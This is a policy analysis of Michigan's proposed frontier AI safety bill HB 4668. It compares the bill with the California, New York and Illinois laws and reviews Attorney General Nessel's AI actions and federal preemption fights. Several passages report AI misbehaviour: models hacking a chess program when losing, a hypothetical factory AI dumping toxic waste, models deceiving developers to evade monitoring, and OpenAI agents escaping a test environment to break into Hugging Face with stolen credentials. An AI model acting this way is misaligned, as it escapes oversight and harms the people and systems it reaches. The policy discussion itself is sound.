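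One argument for this approach is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. A threshold that legislators wrote in 2025 could already be out of date. Outsiders can also criticise a published threshold, and a developer that ignored it would risk a fine.

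The lack of mandatory incident reporting to the state is harder to defend. A developer must state in its protocol when it will report an incident and to which bodies, but the bill doesn't require it to include the state. A company could choose a narrow set of conditions, or name only a federal agency, and Michigan's attorney general might first learn of a serious failure from the news. The attorney general's emergency power would be of little use without prompt information.

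### How it compares with the three state laws

This comparison uses the text of the three states' laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315.

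| | Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None; not enacted | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that meet the $5 million and $100 million computing tests | Developers of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
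| Size of harm | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Incident reports to the state | None required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

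The coverage rules would apply to mostly the same large companies, with some differences. If Keweenaw AI earned $60 million last year, the most extensive duties in the other three states would not apply to it, however powerful its model. If training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, Keweenaw would still have to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but New York and Illinois penalize only companies above the revenue threshold for breaking those duties. Michigan's test is better at covering a well-funded start-up with few customers, while the revenue test is better at keeping a rich company covered between training runs.

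An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act used $5 million and $100 million thresholds much like those in Michigan's bill. New York later replaced them with a revenue threshold, which narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts a complaint about SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, that a threshold nobody could update might eventually cover routine work and miss small, efficient models with dangerous abilities. Michigan's dollar test partly avoids the first problem, because $100 million buys more computing power as prices fall, but it doesn't address the second. HB 4668 also lacks SB 53's requirement that a state department review the law's definitions every year.

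HB 4668 defines the danger to include more cyberattacks than the California, New York and Illinois laws do. Those laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while HB 4668 also counts attacks in which a model assists a human hacker, if the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. But the three laws list a model's escape from its developer's or user's control as a source of catastrophic risk in itself, whereas HB 4668 requires developers to consider it in their tests.

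California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The reporting duty mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been harmed. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

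The three states require a risk summary when a developer releases a new model, which is more timely than the 90-day cycle in Michigan's bill. They also require large developers to send a state office confidential summaries for models in internal use, usually every three months. Michigan's bill would make more of this information public, subject to redaction, but would not require developers to send any of it to an agency automatically.

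Of the three states' laws, Illinois's is the closest to HB 4668. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Michigan could have been first if it had passed HB 4668 in 2025. Illinois's audit clause is also better drafted. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires an assessment of the company's internal controls. On independence, Michigan's bill requires only that the auditor be a reputable third party. Illinois legislators added detail on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets after Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, the AI developer Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI raised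 concerns, according to The X Radio.

### The hearing

Two witnesses testified for HB 4668 before the House Judiciary Committee in 2025. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project in Washington, said the largest companies already followed safety protocols voluntarily, but that competition could tempt them to cut corners. He also said that AI increasingly behaved in ways its creators "struggle to control" and that experts worried time to act was running out.

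Daniel Kroth, a Michigan native and researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, described AI models that hacked a chess program when they were losing. He called this "almost funny" but said similar behavior would be much less so in a hospital or an industrial control system. He also imagined an AI system, used to improve a factory's efficiency, that dumped toxic waste in a river without human direction. HB 4668 would address this only if the developer could foresee harm to more than 100 people or over $1 billion in damage, and if the dumping would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it.

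Rep. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth replied that the company or developer "can be held accountable". Other law may allow that, but HB 4668 gives victims no new right to compensation. When Rep. Brian Begole, also a Republican, asked who would police the companies, Doris pointed to the attorney general and the $1 million fines. Rep. Kelly Breen, a Democrat, asked how the rules would keep up with technology and whether they might conflict with federal law. Doris said his group would support the same bill in Congress but that Congress was too slow.

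### The objections

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "overly burdensome and impractical" in its *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025). It preferred federal legislation to a patchwork of state rules and warned of legal uncertainty for businesses that use open-source tools in good faith.

The bill would not cover most such businesses, because using a model does not make a company a developer. It is less clear about companies that adapt a downloaded model. It doesn't say whether adapting a model counts as developing it, or whether the cost of the original training would count towards the $100 million. A court would probably hesitate to treat a small firm as a large developer on that basis, but adding a sentence to the bill that limits the tests to a company's own computing would remove the doubt. Large companies that release open models would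 still have difficulty, because they would have to plan for modifications they cannot control.

Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, while *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists HB 4668 with the California, New York and Illinois measures as signs of an emerging consensus. Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share a basic design and many definitions but differ in their deadlines and audit rules. HB 4668 would add another set of definitions, and unlike the three laws, it would not let developers satisfy state reporting rules by meeting equivalent federal ones. Its benefit has also shrunk since 2025, because the companies it targets already have to publish safety frameworks in California. Michigan would mainly add the 90-day reports, an earlier or second audit, and the attorney general's power to seek an emergency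 injunction.

HB 4668 has no test based on where a developer is located, though a court would probably require some connection with Michigan, such as customers there. New York's law explicitly requires such a connection. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argued that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia, but this is unconvincing for HB 4668 because a company could not escape the bill simply by leaving.

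The Mackinac Center also predicted class actions over breaches of HB 4668, but the bill has the attorney general enforce its publication and audit rules and creates private suits only for employees who suffer retaliation. The New York and Illinois laws explicitly state that they create no private right to sue, and Michigan could easily copy that clause. The centre's complaint that the bills penalise conduct that is already illegal fits the companion crime bill much better than HB 4668, since no older Michigan law requires AI developers to publish or audit safety protocols.

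According to Nichols, the companion bill, HB 4667, would make it a felony to use or develop AI to commit a crime, with a mandatory eight-year prison term, or to supply AI for someone else's crime, with a mandatory four-year term. Breen objected that the bill could turn a prank into an eight-year felony, and the Mackinac Center objected that the bill's definition of AI would cover sorting a spreadsheet. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025 and has not become law.

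### Where the bill stands

HB 4668 had support from both parties, but Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) predicted that it would stall. Lightner introduced the bill on 24 June 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it without amendment on 10 September, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The next day, the House sent it to the Communications and Technology Committee instead of voting on it, and a week later sent it to the Regulatory Reform Committee. On 19 March 2026 it went back to Communications and Technology, the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025).

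The full House has never voted on HB 4668. Its text still requires developers to comply from 1 January 2026, a date that passed while the bill was in committee. Michigan carries unfinished bills into the second year of a two-year session but not into the next Legislature, so HB 4668 will lapse when this Legislature adjourns for the last time in December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first. The state constitution requires each chamber to have a bill for at least five days before passing it, and the Senate has not yet received this one. If the bill lapses, a member would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

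## What has Attorney General Nessel done about AI, and could federal law override Michigan's rules?

Dana Nessel, a Democrat and Michigan's attorney general since 2019, has acted on AI mostly by joining other states in letters and court filings. The main exception is her challenges to power contracts for AI data centres. No federal AI law now overrides Michigan's rules. In May 2025, the U.S. House passed a ban that would have blocked any law like HB 4668 and part of the deepfake laws, but the Senate removed it. The leading bills before Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

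### Three letters to Congress

On 16 May 2025 Nessel joined a letter opposing a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which a House committee had added to that year's budget bill. The coalition of 39 attorneys general objected that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. "Congress and the federal government should work with states, not against them," Nessel said in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025).

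Nessel's office cited the state's limits on AI in political campaigns and two bills, HB 4047 and HB 4048, as examples from Michigan. The bills let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and make it a crime to spread such deepfakes. Bierlein and Tsernoglou, who had each sponsored part of the 2023 election package, also sponsored these bills, and Whitmer signed them in August 2025.

Republicans in Congress revived the idea of a ban on state AI laws in November 2025, when they considered adding one to the annual defence bill. Nessel and 35 other attorneys general signed a second letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent on 25 November. In her own statement, Nessel said less about elections than about chatbots that encourage self-harm and scammers who pose as a victim's grandchild, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law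 ban*.

The November letter also asked Congress to work with the states on federal protections, and ten months later Nessel asked for federal regulation outright. Michigan News Source went too far when it said she believes that states should regulate AI and the federal government should not.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, prompted that third letter. The company reported on 16 July 2026 that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get in. Nessel and 25 other attorneys general sent the letter to the leaders of Congress in September. They blamed the way companies train AI models, which rewards a model for reaching a goal and can lead it to use reckless means. "Let's not wait for the next crisis to act," Nessel said in The Alpena News' *Attorney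 General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

The coalition asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents with public findings, and international cooperation to pace AI's progress. It also wanted any federal law to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). The letter cited the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of state action (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

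HB 4668 would cover only part of that list. It would have required OpenAI to publish how it tests whether its models evade control, but not to tell Michigan about the break-in.

Signing a multistate letter shows where an attorney general stands but takes little effort. Letitia James of New York led the September coalition and helped lead the November one. Congress dropped both bans that Nessel opposed. The number of Republican signatures on the 2025 letters probably helped, but nobody can isolate Michigan's contribution. The 2026 letter had much less Republican support, and every signatory except Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was a Democrat.

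### Character.AI and OpenAI

Nessel's strongest action on AI products so far has been in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. On 14 October, Nessel joined 39 other attorneys general in a notice asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had been investigating the company since a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a child who used its chatbots.

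The dispute escalated in November, when Character.AI proposed to auction its users' chats. The sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in these chats, and that the buyer would also get their IP addresses. The lead bidder offered $10 million and had been formed the day before Character.AI chose it.

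Michigan and 41 other jurisdictions objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court had already ordered, at the states' urging, the appointment of an ombudsman to study the effects on privacy. The auction was scheduled for 1 December, if rival bidders qualified.

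Nessel did not join two other multistate actions, both against OpenAI. In August 2026, 15 attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in and stop the tests that led to it until OpenAI could show they were safe. Michigan is not on the list of signatories in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangered children. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) names the eight states, and Michigan is not among them.

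Party may explain better than policy why Michigan joined neither the August demand nor the lawsuit. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all 15 attorneys general behind the demand were Republicans, as were all of the eight who sued except Arizona's. Nessel did sign the September letter, whose signatories criticised OpenAI over the same break-in and accused it of playing down what had happened.

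### Acting alone

Acting on her own, Nessel has gone further on electricity for data centres. On 30 October 2026 she challenged the Michigan Public Service Commission's approval of contracts under which the utility DTE would power a Google data centre (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts*, 2026). She had earlier objected when the commission approved, without a full hearing, DTE's contracts for a data centre in Saline Township intended for Oracle and OpenAI. These disputes are about who pays for the new demand for power, and they would not change how anyone builds or uses an AI model.

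Nessel's office brought the Burkman prosecution over deceptive election robocalls, which did not involve AI. The office is not known to have brought a case under the 2023 deepfake laws, although the deepfake ban lets the attorney general seek injunctions.

Nessel does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 4668, even though her office would have enforced it. Her May 2025 statement came before Lightner introduced the bill, and her November statement listed Michigan's existing AI laws but did not mention HB 4668. Since the September 2026 coalition defended similar laws in other states, she presumably would not oppose the idea.

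Eli Savit, a Democrat and the Washtenaw County prosecutor, will succeed Nessel in January 2027. He defeated Doug Lloyd, the Eaton County prosecutor, in the November 2026 election, according to FOX 17's *Democrat Eli Savit to win Michigan’s attorney general race, AP projects* (2026). Savit has no known public position on regulating AI. He will decide how strictly to enforce the deepfake laws, and any version of HB 4668 that a legislator reintroduces next year would give its powers to him.

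### The ten-year ban of 2025

The ban that Nessel opposed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models or systems. HB 4668 fits that description. The deepfake laws are less clear-cut because they regulate people who publish AI-made media, not the software or its maker. A court could have accepted that distinction, but both deepfake laws apply only when someone has used AI, and Nessel's office assumed the ban would threaten them.

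The federal ban made some allowance for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Michigan's ban on deceptive media might have benefited from that allowance if the state Senate had not limited it to AI in 2023. The House version was broader and looked much more like a general law against deception.

Before the budget bill reached the floor, U.S. House Republicans also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. Under that wording, Michigan could probably have kept prosecuting people for election deepfakes but not fining campaigns for unlabelled advertisements, since the label requirement carries only a civil fine. Oddly, the harsher law, which is also more likely to violate the First Amendment, would have survived.

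The U.S. House passed the budget bill by a single vote on 22 May 2025, with all seven of Michigan's Republican representatives in favor and all six Democrats against. Because the bill covered taxes and spending as a whole, that vote is weak evidence of what any of them thought about AI. The Senate's vote is much better evidence because it was on the ban itself. Senators first recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Michigan's two senators, Democrats Gary Peters and Elissa Slotkin, both voted to remove it. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) notes that state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had rallied against the measure.

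### The executive order

President Trump revived the fight on 18 November 2025 by calling for "one Federal Standard". JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that more than 270 state lawmakers joined the attorneys general in opposing a ban on state AI regulation. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. The programme had originally allotted Michigan about $1.6 billion, but only money not needed for building networks was at risk.

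An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. HB 4668 would be an obvious target if Michigan enacted it, because Trump singled out laws that force AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The label requirement is a less likely target, since it mostly affects campaigns. Anyone threatened by the ban on deceptive media can already challenge it on free speech grounds, so a federal lawsuit would mainly add a powerful plaintiff.

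The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, but there is no known federal suit over a Michigan AI law. The order did not stop other states from regulating AI. New York finished rewriting its RAISE Act in 2026, and in July Illinois enacted a law requiring yearly audits.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill narrower than the 2025 ban. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

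The draft would have left Michigan's deepfake laws in place, since they concern what people do with AI, but it probably would have overridden HB 4668. Michigan could have argued that some of the bill's rules are about deployment, such as the duty to explain why a company has released a riskier model, but most of the bill concerns how developers test and secure their models, including ones they never release. Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which HB 4668 closely resembles.

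In return, the draft would have required developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Since HB 4668 has not become law, the draft might have given Michigan's attorney general more power over frontier developers than the office has now.

The drawback would have been a gap in coverage for some smaller developers. For example, Keweenaw AI, the invented start-up with $150 million of computing use and $60 million in revenue, would be too small for the federal rules on large developers. HB 4668 would cover it, but Michigan could not have enforced the bill for three years.

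By December 2026 the approach in Congress had changed. That month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three major proposals: a revised bill from Trahan called the FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under any of them, Michigan could still impose the yearly audits and 90-day reports in HB 4668 if federal requirements were weaker.

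None of the three is law, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to start again.

The table shows how each federal text would affect Michigan's rules.

| Federal text | Label requirement (HB 5141) | Ban on deceptive media (HB 5144) | HB 4668, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 ban, as the House passed it | Probably blocked for ten years | Criminal penalties probably survive | Blocked for ten years |
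| December 2025 executive order | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Same, but a likelier target |
| June 2026 draft | Survives | Survives | Probably blocked for three years |
| December 2026 bills | Survives | Survives | Survives where stronger than federal law |

The Federal Election Campaign Act may already limit the label requirement, because it overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have often read that clause narrowly, but a candidate for Congress could use it to argue that Michigan may not dictate the disclaimers on a federal campaign's advertisements. The clause gives the Department of State a better reason for not applying the requirement to federal candidates than the department's reading of the word "candidate" does.

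### One national standard or state protection?

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models are the same product everywhere. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody wants the rules for a plane to change with each state it flies over, and that there should not be "50 different state rulebooks" for AI. Michigan News Source quoted his comment to counter Nessel. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have also called for national standards, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025).

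The comparison is a good one for HB 4668. A developer trains a model once and sells it nationwide, so a fourth set of deadlines and definitions would add cost for a modest gain in safety. But it works badly for the deepfake laws, because Michigan runs its own elections, and campaigns that advertise to its voters already have to follow its rules on disclosing who paid for an ad.

Castro also argued that existing consumer protection and discrimination laws cover much of the harm that people blame on AI. The Character.AI case partly supports him, since the states in that case rely on general privacy and consumer law. But no general law makes a company publish how it tests for catastrophic risks, a gap that HB 4668 and its counterparts address.

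The best argument for state laws is that Congress has not replaced them. It passed a law against intimate deepfakes in 2025, but it has passed nothing comparable on election deepfakes or frontier developers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that even the June 2026 draft would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. States could not respond if a new danger appeared during the three years. The 2025 ban was harder to defend because it offered no federal protection in exchange for ten years of state inaction.

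Michigan is an awkward example for that side, though. HB 4668 has been in committee since 2025, so Michigan residents depend on disclosures that California and other states require from developers. Some in Michigan have also wanted Congress to act, including Democrats Dingell and Kildee on election deepfakes and the Michigan Chamber of Commerce on frontier developers.

A federal minimum that states may exceed, as in the December bills, would meet Nessel's main demand but leave companies with several sets of paperwork. Michigan legislators could reduce that burden with a new version of HB 4668 that accepts equivalent federal reports, as the other three states' laws do.
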